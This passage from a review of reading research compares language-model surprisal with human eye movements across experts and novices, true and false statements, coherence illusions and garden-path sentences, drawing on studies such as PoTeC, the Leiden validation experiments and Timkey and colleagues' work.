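The eye movements come from *PoTeC* (Jakobi, Kern and colleagues, 2024), which recorded 75 students at the University of Potsdam, all native speakers of German, as they read twelve passages from university textbooks, six about physics and six about biology. The passages averaged 158 words, and each fitted on a single screen. Forty-three students studied biology and 32 studied physics; 28 were in their first semester and 47 were in master's or doctoral programmes.

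Every student read all twelve passages, some in their own field and some outside it. A generally fast reader is fast in both fields, and a difficult passage is difficult for both groups, so neither reading speed nor passage difficulty can produce a difference between experts and novices.

After each passage, the students answered three questions about its content and three that tested their background knowledge of the topic. Specialists wrote the background questions so that nobody could answer them from the passage alone. The corpus also includes surprisal values from several language models, so it comes close to providing the data needed to analyse surprisal, reading time and knowledge together for each fact, which nobody has yet done. But the background questions cover the general topic, so the answers don't show which of a passage's facts a student already knew.

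Jakobi and colleagues labelled the technical terms by hand. These include words that usually only specialists understand, such as "homolog" in biology, and generally understood words, such as "Proteine" (proteins). They make up about a fifth of the words in the corpus. Because these terms are the fact-bearing words of the texts, the corpus is mainly relevant to whether readers and models respond alike to such words.

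Researchers define "expert" differently. Jakobi and colleagues reserve "expert reading" for master's and doctoral students reading in their own field. Škrjanec and Demberg count every student, even those in their first semester, as an expert in their own subject and a novice in the other. They call this an oversimplification, but the students' answers support the classification, since on average they did better on both kinds of question in their own field. The contrast is still mild because physics students know some biology, and complete beginners would probably differ more from experts.

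Choosing students from neighbouring subjects makes it easier to separate their knowledge of a subject from their general reading experience. Škrjanec and Demberg mention that Troyer and colleagues struggled to make this separation in a study of people's knowledge of the Harry Potter books, because the people who knew the most about the books also tended to read more.

### Faster reading, mainly at technical terms

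Experts read faster on all three measures, after allowing for each word's length, frequency and position in the text. Technical terms slowed everyone down, but slowed experts less. The table's second column gives Škrjanec and Demberg's estimates, with 95% confidence intervals. The last two columns are approximate because they are calculated from their rounded regression coefficients.

| Measure | Experts' advantage | At technical terms | At common words |
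|---|---|---|---|
| First-pass time | 11 ms (8 to 13) | 25 ms | close to 0 |
| Go-past time | 23 ms (18 to 27) | 50 ms | close to 0 |
| Total time | 81 ms (77 to 85) | 120 ms | 50 ms |

The published estimates give technical terms and common words equal weight. Four words in five are common, so the experts' average advantage in running text is smaller than the second column suggests.

On the first pass, experts read common words barely faster than novices did. Over the whole reading, however, experts spent less time on those words too, evidently because novices returned to parts of the text that had given them little trouble at first. A student who doesn't know what a replication fork is, for example, may well reread the whole sentence that mentions one. Novices still understood the passages less well, so rereading did not make up for their missing knowledge.

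### Matching the model to the reader

Škrjanec and Demberg started with GerPT2, a 163-million-parameter German version of the smallest GPT-2 model. They collected about 10.6 million words of biology articles and 6.5 million words of physics articles from the German Wikipedia and a popular-science magazine's website, and trained the model further on each subject in two ways.

Full fine-tuning continues the model's ordinary training and changes all its parameters, so new material can overwrite what it learned before. Adapter training inserts small layers between the existing ones and trains only the new layers. With both methods, the surprisal of common words hardly changed during training, while that of technical terms fell, especially in the field the model was being trained on.

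The researchers then assigned surprisal values to readers in two ways. Reader-matched surprisal comes from the model trained on the student's own subject, and text-matched surprisal comes from the model trained on the subject of the passage. The two differ only when students read outside their own subject. When a physics student reads about biology, for example, reader-matched surprisal comes from the physics model and text-matched surprisal from the biology model. The comparison therefore tests whether a model without special training in biology describes a physics student's difficulties with a biology text better than a model with that training.

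The next table shows how much each kind of surprisal improved the statistical fit. Each value is a sum over all the observations for a measure, more than 100,000 in each case, not an average per word.

| Measure | Original GerPT2 | Text-matched | Reader-matched |
|---|---|---|---|
| First-pass time | 77.2 | 83.6 | 85.8 |
| Go-past time | 110.6 | 114.5 | 154.6 |
| Total time | 141.3 | 145.4 | 175.8 |

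Reader-matched surprisal improved the fit 40% more than the original model's surprisal for go-past time and 24% more for total time. It also did significantly better than text-matched surprisal on both of these late measures, but the two were practically equal on first-pass time. Text-matched surprisal was significantly better than the original model's only on first-pass time, so predicting the text more accurately did little to help predict rereading.

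The baseline already included each reader's expertise, whether each word was a technical term, and the interaction of the two, so it could account for novices being slower overall or slower at technical terms as a class. The gain from reader-matched surprisal must therefore come at least partly from information about which words slow which group.

The comparison has some weaknesses. The full regression models needed too much memory for the significance tests, so Škrjanec and Demberg used simpler ones that treat all observations as independent, which makes the differences look more certain than they are. They also never let the slope of the original model's surprisal differ between experts and novices. If novices react more strongly to every improbable word, letting the slope differ might produce much of the same gain without a specialised model.

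### Too much training

With full fine-tuning on a field's texts, the fit to go-past and total time improved until about 1,024 training steps and then declined, though for the physics model the decline began as early as step 256. By the last step, 16,384, the fully fine-tuned models predicted texts in their own field very well but had become worse at predicting ordinary German. Adapters learned more slowly, and the biology adapter might have improved further with more training.

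After heavy training, a language model predicts technical terms better than students do, much as very large models predict rare words better than human readers do.

The best amount of training also depended on the reading measure. Adapters trained for 256 steps best fitted first-pass time, while those trained for 4,096 best fitted go-past and total time. Škrjanec and Demberg offer two explanations, both of which they call speculative. Experts and novices may differ too little on the first pass for a strongly specialised model to help. Or a model may first learn which words are frequent in its new field, which matters for recognising words, and only later learn how they are used in context.

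### Facts, vocabulary and style

One of the biology passages explains that during a certain kind of DNA repair, RecA and several other proteins cause a stalled replication fork to dissolve. A biology student might read this easily because the word "Replikationsgabel" (replication fork) is familiar, because biologists often use this wording to describe stalled forks, or because the student has learned what RecA does. Only the last is knowledge of the stated fact. A model trained on biology articles learns all three, so its better fit can't show which one helped.

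Familiarity with individual words may explain much of the advantage of reader-matched surprisal. The baseline takes word frequencies from general German, which understates how often biology students have met biological terms, and reader-matched surprisal may simply correct for this. Michaelov and Levy cite research suggesting that frequency alone could explain much of surprisal's effect on reading times. An easy test would be to count words separately in the biology and physics training texts and add each group's frequencies to the baseline. If reader-matched surprisal still helped, word familiarity would be a much less likely explanation.

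The timing of the gains weakly suggests that more than vocabulary is involved. *Reader Proficiency Shapes Layer-wise Surprisal Profiles* compared second-language readers of English who scored high and low on a vocabulary test. In 10 of 12 language models, surprisal's power to predict first-pass time lay in deeper layers for low scorers than for high scorers. For total time, this was true of only 4 models. Vocabulary therefore made a difference mainly on the first pass, whereas matching a model to the reader's field improved predictions mainly for later reading. But the two studies used different readers and methods, and an unfamiliar word can also make a reader go back to earlier text.

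Reader-matched surprisal also left most of the experts' advantage unexplained. After Škrjanec and Demberg added it, the advantage fell from 81 ms to about 70 ms in total time and from 23 ms to about 15 ms in go-past time. It hardly changed in first-pass time. If knowledge affects reading only by changing what readers expect, as Levy's causal bottleneck implies, a model with exactly the students' expectations should have removed the advantage. The data are compatible with two explanations. A small model trained on Wikipedia may match students' expectations poorly, or knowledge may also help in ways unrelated to prediction, for instance by making a statement easier to understand once the reader has recognised its words.

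To separate the effect of knowing facts from the effect of knowing words, researchers would need passages that use words equally familiar to both groups but state facts only one group has learned. Physics students know the word "protein", for example, but few probably know what a particular protein does.

### Differences between individual readers

Readers also differ in how strongly they respond to surprisal. In *Language models emulate certain cognitive profiles*, Haller, Bolliger and Jäger (2024) studied 61 native German speakers who had taken 13 tests of memory, attention, intelligence and reading fluency. They calculated surprisal with five models, from a small GPT-2 to Mixtral, and used it to predict first-pass reading times.

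On most tests, people with higher scores slowed down less for each additional bit of surprisal. Reading fluency and working-memory span made the greatest difference. The clear exception was the Simon test, which measures the ability to suppress an automatic response. People who did well on it slowed down more. Haller and colleagues suggest that fluent readers cope easily with unexpected words, while less fluent readers depend more on prediction. The pattern may not hold for everyone, since Berzak and Levy, whom they cite, found that more proficient second-language readers were more sensitive to predictability.

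When the researchers split the readers at the median vocabulary size, all five models fitted the readers with smaller vocabularies better than those with larger ones. This is odd if large models resemble people who know a lot. Haller and colleagues explain that a model always treats rare words as less probable than common ones, while people with large vocabularies have little trouble with either. A simpler possibility is that skilled readers respond less to surprisal. Surprisal would then improve the fit less for them even if a model reproduced their expectations perfectly, so a better fit for one group does not show that the model shares that group's knowledge.

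These results make it harder to compare readers who know a fact with readers who don't. The "Tupelo" example relied on the assumption that everyone slows down by the same number of milliseconds per bit, but people who know more facts may also be more fluent, and would then slow down less at every surprising word. The Potsdam design largely avoids this problem, because each reader is an expert on six passages and a novice on the other six. The problem is harder to avoid in studies of single individuals, because a person's response to surprisal can vary considerably from day to day.

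### Can surprisal theory be tested?

If researchers may choose a different language model for each group of readers, they might always be able to find one that fits. Cotterell (2026), in *Surprisal Theory is Tautological (without Rational Grounding)*, proves a strong version of this objection. Take any pattern of reading difficulty, and let $d(w \mid c)$ be the difficulty of word $w$ in context $c$. It is then possible to define a language model, written here in base 2, by

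$$q(w \mid c) = \frac{2^{-d(w \mid c)}}{\sum_{w'} 2^{-d(w' \mid c)}}$$

The surprisal of each word under this model equals its difficulty plus a constant that depends only on the context. Suppose three words can come next, with difficulties of 0, 1 and 1. The formula turns these into weights of 1, 1/2 and 1/2, which add to 2, so the probabilities are 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4. The surprisals are 1, 2 and 2 bits, each one more than the word's difficulty. The theory allows each context its own baseline, so the added constant makes no difference. The construction would work just as well if readers slowed down only at words containing the letter "k". It requires only mild conditions, mainly that finishing a sentence never becomes endlessly difficult.

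Cotterell concludes that the theory predicts nothing until the model is chosen on some basis other than reading times. For about twenty years, researchers tacitly assumed that the right model was the one closest to the process that produced ordinary text, which implied that better language models should predict reading better. The poor fit of the largest models contradicts that, and Cotterell argues that the choice must now depend on independently established facts about readers, such as the limits of their memory.

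*An Existence Proof for Neural Language Models That Can Explain Garden-Path Effects* (2026) describes language models fine-tuned on reading times for sentences that initially mislead readers about their grammar. Ordinary surprisal underestimates how much such sentences slow people down, but the fine-tuned models reproduced the effect. They still failed to reproduce some effects of memory.

*Surprisal is Not a Theory* (Buxó-Lugo, De Santo and colleagues, 2026) objects more generally to choosing models by their fit. GPT-2 and a small Pythia model had very similar final predictions (a correlation of 0.92), but those predictions developed differently across the models' layers. A good fit therefore reveals little about how readers arrive at their expectations. The paper also notes that surprisal seemed to work well on Natural Stories despite the alignment error, which should make us wary of treating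 a good fit as an explanation.

Škrjanec and Demberg matched language models to students by degree subject, not by reading times, and background questions confirmed that the groups differed in knowledge. This does drop a testable restriction, since Cotterell notes that surprisal theory normally assumes one language model for all readers. But the prediction could still have failed, because surprisal from models matched to the text might have fitted the reading times better. A model built to fit the reading times could also have accounted for the experts' whole advantage, whereas the matched models left most of it unexplained. I think independently measured knowledge answers the objection on this point.

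Other choices still depended on reading times. Škrjanec and Demberg used a small model because earlier studies had found that small models fit readers better, and for their final comparison they picked the amount of training that gave the best fit. This probably did not create the advantage over text-matched surprisal, which fitted about equally well at every stage of training. The best amount of training also differed between first-pass time and the late measures, which is a harder problem. Surprisal theory assumes a reader has one set of expectations at each word, so it can't explain why a lightly trained model would better fit the first look at a word while a heavily trained one would better fit rereading.

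The background questions could remove much of this freedom. Before looking at any eye movements, researchers could give every saved version of the model the same 36 questions and select the versions whose scores came closest to each group's. A model as small as GerPT2 might score little better than chance, so they would probably need a larger one.

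## True and false statements about history

The Potsdam students read accurate textbook passages, so their eye movements can show what happens when a reader lacks a fact, but not how readers respond to false statements. In each of three experiments at Leiden University, people read short texts about famous events, and some of the texts contained a false statement about something most of the readers knew.

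### Four versions of each text

Van Moort, Koornneef and van den Broek (2020), in *Differentiating Text-Based and Knowledge-Based Validation Processes during Reading*, recorded the eye movements of 47 native Dutch speakers as they read 80 texts of ten sentences each. The eighth sentence, the target, was either true or false. In one text, the true version was "The Statue of Liberty was delivered from France to the United States", and the false version had "was not delivered" instead. The five sentences before the target either led readers to expect the delivery, by describing a public lottery and a finished statue, or made it seem doubtful, by describing money problems and delays. Both versions of these five sentences were accurate.

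Each text had four versions, which combined two contexts with two targets. Each person read one version of every text, and different people read different versions, so a difference between true and false sentences can't come from the topics. Negation can't explain it either, because half of the true targets and half of the false ones contained "not" or "never". For example, "Jack the Ripper was never caught" is true and contains a negation, while "The Titanic withstood the damage" is false and doesn't. The researchers dropped a text about Stephen Hawking because his death had changed which version was true.

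Researchers had tested the facts for an earlier study, *Validation* (van Moort, Koornneef and van den Broek, 2018). Thirty people judged statements on 98 topics as true or false, and the researchers kept the 80 topics that at least 70% judged correctly. On average, 87% of the answers were right. If people who didn't know a fact guessed at random, they would have been right about half the time, so about a quarter of readers did not know a typical fact. For them, the false version would not have contradicted anything they knew. The effects of falsity on people who knew the facts were therefore probably larger than the averages suggest. The eye-tracking participants also completed a questionnaire about the topics, but the study's statistical models do not include their answers.

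### Longer first passes and more rereading

The table gives the averages for the target sentence. The last row gives them for the sentence after it, which was the same in all four versions. A sentence's first-pass time here is the sum of the first-pass times of its words.

| Measure | True, fits the context | True, conflicts with it | False, fits the context | False, conflicts with it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
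| First-pass time | 1471 ms | 1454 ms | 1611 ms | 1658 ms |
| Chance of a look-back from a word | 15% | 18% | 19% | 20% |
| Go-past time | 2032 ms | 2134 ms | 2218 ms | 2360 ms |
| Chance of rereading the sentence | 48% | 54% | 58% | 62% |
| Rereading time | 405 ms | 439 ms | 480 ms | 543 ms |
| First-pass time on the next sentence | 1897 ms | 1948 ms | 1991 ms | 2028 ms |

People spent about 172 ms longer on false sentences than on true ones during the first pass, an increase of 12%. They also looked back from false sentences more often and were more likely to reread them. When a statement was false, they spent about 87 ms longer on the first pass through the next sentence.

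Conflicts with the earlier text had weaker effects, which at first depended on whether the sentence was true. They added about 47 ms to the first pass through a false sentence but nothing to the first pass through a true one, where readers looked back more often instead. For example, readers who have just read that France could not afford the gift apparently check the earlier text when they read that the statue arrived, without slowing down on that sentence. False statements and conflicts with the text each affected go-past time and rereading, whether or not the other was present. Only false statements reliably slowed the first pass through the next sentence.

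Van Moort and colleagues acknowledge that the knowledge contradictions may have had larger effects because they were stronger. The false sentences were plainly wrong, while the conflicting contexts only made an event unlikely. The results therefore don't yet show that readers care more about what they know than about what they have just read.

The 2018 study had used the same texts with 58 students, who pressed a key to see each new sentence. False targets took 260 ms longer to read than true ones, and targets that conflicted with the context took 192 ms longer than those that fit it. The gap between the two effects was much smaller than in first-pass eye movements, possibly because these students could not look back and had to deal with any conflict while the target was on the screen. They also took 152 ms longer to read the sentence after a false target, but showed no such delay after a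 target that conflicted with the context. By the last sentence of the text, neither kind of contradiction had an effect.

### Reading goals and familiar topics

Van Moort, Koornneef and colleagues (*Validation Processes and Reading Purpose*, 2022) asked 120 students to read 40 of the texts one sentence at a time. Half knew they would take a memory test the next day, and the other half were only told to read attentively. The students preparing for the test read more slowly, but the effects of falsity and of conflicts with the context did not differ significantly between the groups. False targets took 365 ms longer to read than true ones in the test group and 292 ms longer in the other group. The difference between these delays was close to significance (p = 0.07), so the experiment does not rule out a modest influence of the reader's goal. The 2018 study, which directed readers' attention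 either to their own knowledge or to the text, had found no such influence.

After each text, the students also rated how much of its information was new to them, on a scale from 0 to 100. They took about 15% longer to read false sentences than true ones when a text was mostly familiar, and about 9% longer when much of it was new. The gap was larger for familiar texts because students read true sentences faster when they knew the topic, but familiarity did not reliably change the time they spent on false ones.

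Surprisal alone would suggest a different pattern, in which familiarity with a topic mainly slows people down at false statements. Suppose that a reader who does not know what happened to the statue thinks "delivered" and "not delivered" equally likely, and that a reader who knows gives them probabilities of 0.99 and 0.01. Knowing the fact lowers the surprisal of the true version by only 1 bit but raises that of the false version by 5.6 bits. Familiarity may have had this slowing effect in the experiment, if it also made all sentences about the topic easier to read and the two effects cancelled out at false statements.

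These ratings come closer than the Potsdam background questions to measuring what each reader knew about each text, but they are still imperfect. They cover the whole text rather than the fact in the target sentence. They also depended on which version the student had just read. Texts with a false target received an average rating of about 39, compared with about 34 for texts with a true one, presumably because a false statement about the Statue of Liberty would be new to any reader.

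### Detection and repair

Psychologists have two main accounts of validation. One is O'Brien and Cook's RI-Val model, named after resonance, integration and validation, which divides comprehension into three overlapping processes. Reading a sentence first brings to mind related information from the text and from long-term memory. The reader then connects this information with the sentence, and finally checks the connections against whatever else is active in memory. Each process starts a little later than the one before and continues until it is complete. The checking may finish during the next sentence, because the eyes move on once the current one makes enough sense. O'Brien and Cook call this point the coherence threshold and assume that it varies with the reader, the text and the task.

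The other account, developed by Richter and colleagues, separates detecting an inconsistency from repairing it. Detection is a routine part of understanding a sentence, needs little effort and does not depend on the reader's goals. Repair is slow, and readers attempt it only if they are motivated and have mental capacity to spare. They may suspect that they misunderstood something earlier, decide that the text is wrong, or look for an explanation that would make both statements true.

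The two accounts are compatible, because RI-Val is mainly about how readers detect a problem and the two-step account is more about what they do afterwards. Both fit the finding that goals made little difference. RI-Val predicts the delay on the sentence after a false statement, since the checking may still be going on. But if students preparing for a test set a higher threshold, they should finish more of the checking before they move on, and the delay on the next sentence should shrink. The 2022 study found no sign of this. In the eye-tracking study, people with a larger working memory reread less, but working memory had no effect on the first pass, which agrees with the idea that detection is easy and later processing is not. The division is only approximate, because some repair could happen during a long first pass.

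*Source credibility modulates the validation of implausible information* (Wertgen and Richter, 2020) reviews further evidence that people routinely detect false statements. In one kind of experiment, people read a sentence and then do a task in which its truth is irrelevant, such as judging the colour of a word. Whether the sentence was true still affects their responses. In the paper's own reading-time experiment, a character in a short story said something clearly true or clearly false, for instance that the Atlantic is the biggest ocean in the world. People read false statements more slowly when an expert made them than when a non-expert did. This fits surprisal theory well, since readers presumably expect experts to be right.

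It is less clear whether one mechanism checks a sentence against both the reader's knowledge and the earlier text. In her doctoral thesis, *What you read vs. what you know*, van Moort (2022) compares the results of all her experiments and favours partly separate mechanisms. Her evidence includes brain scans in which some regions responded mostly to conflicts with knowledge and others mostly to the fit with the text. But rereading was much the same for both kinds of conflict, and she does not rule out a single mechanism.

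### Where a sentence becomes false

In "Elvis Presley was born in the city of Memphis", the word "Memphis" makes the statement false, and researchers could compare the time people spend on it with the time they spend on "Tupelo" in the true version. The false sentence about the Statue of Liberty has no such word. It differs from the true version only in "not", and "The Statue of Liberty was not" isn't yet false, because it could continue truthfully with "delivered in one piece". The sentence becomes false only as the reader takes in "delivered from France to the United States", which is accurate in the true version.

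A fact-bearing word and a false statement can therefore require different measurements. The surprisal of "not" indicates how unexpected a negation is at that point, and the words after it may be almost as predictable in the false version as in the true one. Adding up the surprisal of all the words gives the negative log probability of the whole sentence, which is a better measure to compare with the truth of a statement, but it also includes differences unrelated to truth. If "not" has a surprisal of 6 bits, it adds 6 bits to the false sentence about the statue, but "never" also adds bits to the true sentence about Jack the Ripper. The Leiden experiments balanced such differences across the texts, but their reported times are for whole sentences, so they can't show at which word readers began to slow down.

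### Less attention to false headlines

A study of news headlines appears to show the opposite of the Leiden results. Hansen, Hansen and colleagues (2020), in *Factuality Checking in News Headlines with Eye Tracking*, showed 55 people 108 headlines in groups of three and asked them to choose the most recent in each group. Two headlines in each group were true and one was false, but the participants did not know this. The researchers made each false headline by reversing part of a real one, for example changing "most expensive cities" to "least expensive cities".

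People spent less time looking at the false headlines, by about a tenth of a standard deviation in total fixation time. The difference came from fewer fixations, since neither the average fixation nor the first one was reliably shorter. The eye tracker took only 30 measurements a second, compared with 1,000 in the Leiden study, so it could easily have missed small differences in the length of single fixations. Hansen and colleagues also trained a program to recognise false headlines from the eye movements of 28 readers at a time. Given one true and one false headline, it ranked them correctly about 69% of the time.

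The task may explain much of the disagreement. To decide which headline is the most recent, people must remember when the events happened. A true headline can bring back a memory, which people need time to date and compare with others. A false headline describes something that never happened, so people may dismiss it quickly. In the Leiden experiments, people had to make sense of a single text and could not ignore the sentence that did not fit. The two groups of readers may also have differed in what they knew. Hansen and colleagues chose news that the public should have heard about, but did not test whether their participants had.

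The headline study also has a statistical problem, because every participant saw the same 36 false headlines and the same 72 true ones. The false headlines may have been less interesting or easier to read for reasons unrelated to their falsity. The analysis controlled for headline length and position on the screen but not for other differences between headlines. The Leiden group compared true and false versions of the same texts and controlled for differences between texts, so its results are better evidence of how falsity itself affects reading. The headline study mainly shows that we can't assume people will look longer at something because it is false.

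### The Moses illusion

People often miss a false detail if it fits the topic. Many people answer "two" when asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the Ark, even though they know the story is about Noah. *Do large language models resemble humans in language use?* (2023) gives another example, in which a question about a comic strip calls Snoopy a black and white cat. Many people do not notice that Snoopy is a dog. They are more likely to notice the error if the question calls him a "mouse", which is less similar in meaning to "dog" than "cat" is.

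A common explanation is that readers settle for a good-enough interpretation. *What Can Eye Movements Tell Us about Higher Level Comprehension?* reports a similar effect for words that refer back to something mentioned earlier. The time people spent on a wrong word depended on how much it had in common with the right one, not on whether it was correct.

Wertgen and Richter cite experiments by Williams and colleagues in which errors of the Moses type disrupted readers even when they did not detect them. Grammatical errors seem to work differently. *Agreement Errors Disrupt Eye Movements in Reading Only When They Are Detected* reports that a verb that did not agree with its subject affected eye movements only if the reader noticed the error. A slowdown at a false statement therefore does not prove that the reader knows something is wrong, and a reader who does not slow down may still have the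 knowledge needed to detect the error.

The illusion is also a difficult case for surprisal. In the question about Moses, nothing is definitely false until the word "Ark", which is easy to predict after "animals of each kind". "Moses" may be somewhat unexpected, but he is a biblical figure and suits the topic. Low surprisal for both words would fit the behaviour of readers who miss the error, but would not indicate that the question rests on a false assumption.

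Language models can make the same mistake in their answers. In *Thinking Fast and Slow in Large Language Models* (2022), a very old version of GPT-3 accepted the false detail in 72% of such questions. One question asked which artist designed the Sagrada Familia "located in Madrid", but the church is in Barcelona. *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* (2026) uses "semantic illusion" more broadly, for any false answer from a model that gets an equivalent question right and so evidently has the knowledge. A model's answer to a question is different from its surprisal for the words in the question, and these experiments did not compare the two.

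### Surprisal for true and false sentences

No study found so far has calculated a model's surprisal for matched true and false statements and compared it with how long people took to read them. A rough calculation suggests that surprisal would explain only a small part of the Leiden results. At 2.3 ms per bit, the figure from Berzak and colleagues, an extra 172 ms of first-pass time corresponds to 75 bits of extra surprisal. Even at 4 ms per bit, the top of the range that Wilcox and colleagues found, the figure is 43 bits, which would make the false sentence almost nine trillion times less probable than the true one.

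Readers are very unlikely to have found the false sentences that improbable. Half of the texts contained one, always in the eighth sentence, so readers should have come to expect false statements after a while. The slopes might be steeper for readers' own expectations, but they would have to be many times steeper to close the gap. More likely, checking a statement takes extra time beyond what readers need to process unexpected words. This would contradict Levy's causal bottleneck, according to which falsity can slow readers only by making words less probable.

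Researchers could run a direct test without new participants, because the Leiden group has published the reading times from its 2022 study. They could calculate the surprisal of each target sentence in its context, using a model that answers questions about these facts correctly. If false sentences still took longer to read after controlling for surprisal, the model's surprisal would not fully explain the difference. Researchers could also check whether the model's surprisal for a false sentence falls when the context makes the event doubtful.

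Brain recordings provide some indirect evidence. The N400 is a change in the brain's electrical activity that peaks about 400 ms after a meaningful word and is larger when the word is hard to predict from its context. Van Moort and colleagues cite an experiment by Hagoort and others with sentences about Dutch trains, which people in the Netherlands know are yellow. The statement that the trains are white produced an N400 effect in Dutch participants, although its grammar and wording were correct.

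Surprisal generally predicts the N400 well. *How well does surprisal explain N400 amplitude under different experimental conditions?* (2020) tested two older neural language models on sentences from earlier experiments. Words that were absurd or untypical in their context had higher surprisal and produced larger N400s, though the models did not reproduce every human result. Michaelov, Bardolph and colleagues (2024), in *Strong Prediction*, found that surprisal from GPT-3 accounted for several N400 effects. The relationship may not be linear. In *On the Mathematical Relationship Between Contextual Probability and N400 Amplitude*, the best single predictor was surprisal raised to the power of 0.6, so doubling surprisal increases the predicted response by only about half.

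None of these comparisons used pairs of true and false statements. Prediction alone could explain the result for Dutch trains, because people who know that the trains are yellow also expect the word "yellow". A model would reproduce the result only if its training text had made "yellow" similarly predictable.

In *Co-Registered Eye-Movements and Brain Potentials Reveal Multiple Effects of Context*, words that made no sense in their sentence disrupted reading as soon as people looked at them. They also had longer go-past times than words that were unexpected but made sense. The longer times could come from readers checking what they had read, but the absurd words may also have been even less probable than the unexpected ones.

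### Coherence illusions in Dutch

*When Context Misleads* (Takmaz, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) directly compares surprisal with eye movements for contradictions within a text. It tests ten language models, six trained for Dutch and four multilingual, on short stories from earlier experiments with Dutch readers. In one story, Megan eats one piece of fruit but not another. The next morning she "again" eats an apple, which makes sense only if she has eaten one before.

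The table shows the average surprisal of the last sentence's object ("an apple" in this story) in the four versions of 36 such stories. The small model is a GPT-Neo with 125 million parameters, and the large one is GEITje, with 7 billion.

| What Megan did earlier | Coherent with "again"? | Small model | Large model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ate an apple, did not eat another apple | Yes | 5.6 bits | 3.6 bits |
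| Ate an apple, did not eat a pear | Yes | 7.1 bits | 4.7 bits |
| Ate a pear, did not eat an apple | No | 8.1 bits | 8.5 bits |
| Ate a pear, did not eat another pear | No | 13.3 bits | 17.4 bits |

The third version produces what psychologists call a coherence illusion. The story is incoherent, but people read the last sentence more easily than in the fourth version, apparently because they remember an apple and lose track of whether Megan ate it. In all ten models, surprisal was also much lower in the third version than in the fourth.

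Much of that reduction may be due to repetition. The fourth version never mentions an apple, and language models tend to give higher probabilities to words that have already appeared, even when the result is factually wrong. Comparing the second and third versions is a fairer test of whether a model follows the story, because both mention one apple, though in different places. The difference between them was 3.9 bits for the large model but only 1 bit for the small one. In another experiment, with two characters, the difference was 3.6 bits for the large model and 0.1 bits for the small one, so the small model barely distinguished a character who had eaten an apple from one who had only been near someone else eating one.

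An earlier study, *Can Language Models Be Tricked by Language Illusions?* (2023), reached a different conclusion about illusions. It tested four models on sentences that people tend to accept although something is wrong with them, and none of the models was consistently misled in the way people are. The results may differ because those illusions arise within a single sentence and are harder to produce by repeating a word.

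Takmaz and colleagues then compared surprisal from the small and large models with eye movements from two experiments. At the words "an apple eaten" (the Dutch word order), higher surprisal went with longer reading times in nearly every comparison. When the large model's surprisal was one standard deviation higher, total reading time was about 7% longer in the first experiment and about 12% longer in the second.

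They also analyzed surprisal and the version of the story together. If surprisal captured everything that made the incoherent stories harder, the version should have had no further effect. It mostly had none on the time people spent on these words before first moving past them. Whether the character had really eaten an apple had a significant further effect on that time in only one of the four combinations of model and experiment. For total time, the effect was significant in all four. The models may not match readers' expectations well enough, but the result also fits the idea that people return to a sentence to check it, for reasons that surprisal does not measure.

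## Looking back at earlier words

In the Dutch stories about apples, surprisal mostly accounted for the time readers took before first moving past the critical words, but not for the total time they spent on them. Timkey and colleagues found a similar but much larger gap in sentences whose grammar misleads the reader. Their study, which appeared in August 2026, recorded the eye movements of 368 people and compared them with 409 sets of surprisal estimates.

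"The hiker found the dog was a delightful companion" is a garden-path sentence. When they reach "dog", most readers assume that the hiker came across a dog. "Was" doesn't fit that reading, so they have to reinterpret "the dog" as the subject of a new clause. Adding "that" after "found" prevents the mistake. Psycholinguists compare how people read "was" with and without "that", and call the difference a garden-path effect.

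Surprisal theory explains the effect without assuming that readers make a mistake. On this account, they consider both interpretations from the start, and "was" is much less probable when "that" is missing. If Levy's causal bottleneck is right, the lower probability should account for the whole effect, including any extra looks back at earlier words.

### Predicting difficult sentences from ordinary ones

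Each participant read 52 test sentences, some with a grammatical difficulty and some without, mixed with 40 ordinary sentences from the Provo corpus. The surprisal estimates came from language models including GPT-2, Pythia, models that lose part of the context, and models that build an explicit grammatical analysis.

For each set of estimates, Timkey and colleagues fitted a statistical model to the ordinary sentences alone to measure how reading changes with surprisal, word length, word frequency and position. They then used the model to predict how people would read the difficult sentences. If the same mechanism is at work in both, the milliseconds per bit found in ordinary sentences should also accurately predict reading times for garden-path sentences.

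They also distinguished between cases where readers moved on to the right after a word and cases where they looked back. Forward reading time is the first-pass time on a word when the reader then moved on. Go-past time here covers only the cases where the reader looked back, so it is much longer than the usual average over all readers. The table shows how much the ambiguity increased each measure, averaged over three types of garden-path sentence. The critical word is the one that rules out the first interpretation, such as "was".

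| Measure | Critical word: observed | Best prediction | Next word: observed | Best prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forward reading time | 17 ms | 12 ms | 16 ms | 12 ms |
| Rate of look-backs | 92% | 8% | 102% | 21% |
| Go-past time after a look-back | 313 ms | 29 ms | 584 ms | 29 ms |

When readers continued without looking back, surprisal predicted roughly the right delay. The observed delay of 17 ms is uncertain (95% interval 6 to 27 ms), but the prediction is well inside that range. The main exception was the word after the critical word in sentences such as "The suspect sent the file deserves further investigation", where the delay was 33 ms and GPT-2 predicted 11 ms.

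Look-backs nearly doubled, while the best model predicted an increase of less than a tenth at the critical word. The predicted go-past times were 11 times too short at that word and 20 times too short at the next. Larger and better-trained models did worse because they predicted smaller garden-path effects.

Sentences that are difficult for another reason gave a similar result for look-backs. "The bus driver who the kids followed" is harder than "the bus driver who followed the kids", although neither leads readers to a lasting misinterpretation. Look-backs from "the" were 109% more frequent in the harder version, while the largest predicted increase was 36%. The effects on go-past time were much smaller than in garden-path sentences.

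Forward reading time excludes every occasion when the reader looked back, probably including those when the reader had the most trouble. The good predictions therefore apply only to reading that went smoothly. Timkey and colleagues report that conventional measures, which combine occasions with and without looking back, generally led to the same conclusions but made the contrast harder to see.

They suggest that surprisal reflects the effort of recognising a word, and perhaps of successfully fitting it into the sentence, and that readers look back when they fail to fit it in. This resembles E-Z Reader, an established model of eye movements in which recognising words moves the eyes forward and failed comprehension can interrupt that movement. They also cite an experiment that recorded brain activity and eye movements together. Words that made no sense at the end of a sentence produced an N400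 whether or not the reader looked back. When the reader looked back, the words also produced a large P600, a later response that researchers associate with detecting errors or with difficulty in combining words.

The gap could also matter in practice. The US National Science Foundation, which supported the study, describes tests in which one AI system plays a person following another system's instructions (*What human reading reveals about AI prediction capabilities*). If the simulated person doesn't get confused where real people do, these tests will miss unclear instructions.

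### How much surprisal would be needed

Perhaps the models are right about the mechanism and merely underestimate how surprised readers are. To see how large the underestimate would have to be, Timkey and colleagues took the steepest slope that their estimates for go-past time allowed, 12.4 ms per bit. They used 419 ms as the lower end of the plausible range for the effect at the word after the critical one. The surprisal of that word would then have to differ between the two versions of the sentence by

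$$\frac{419\ \text{ms}}{12.4\ \text{ms per bit}} \approx 34\ \text{bits}$$

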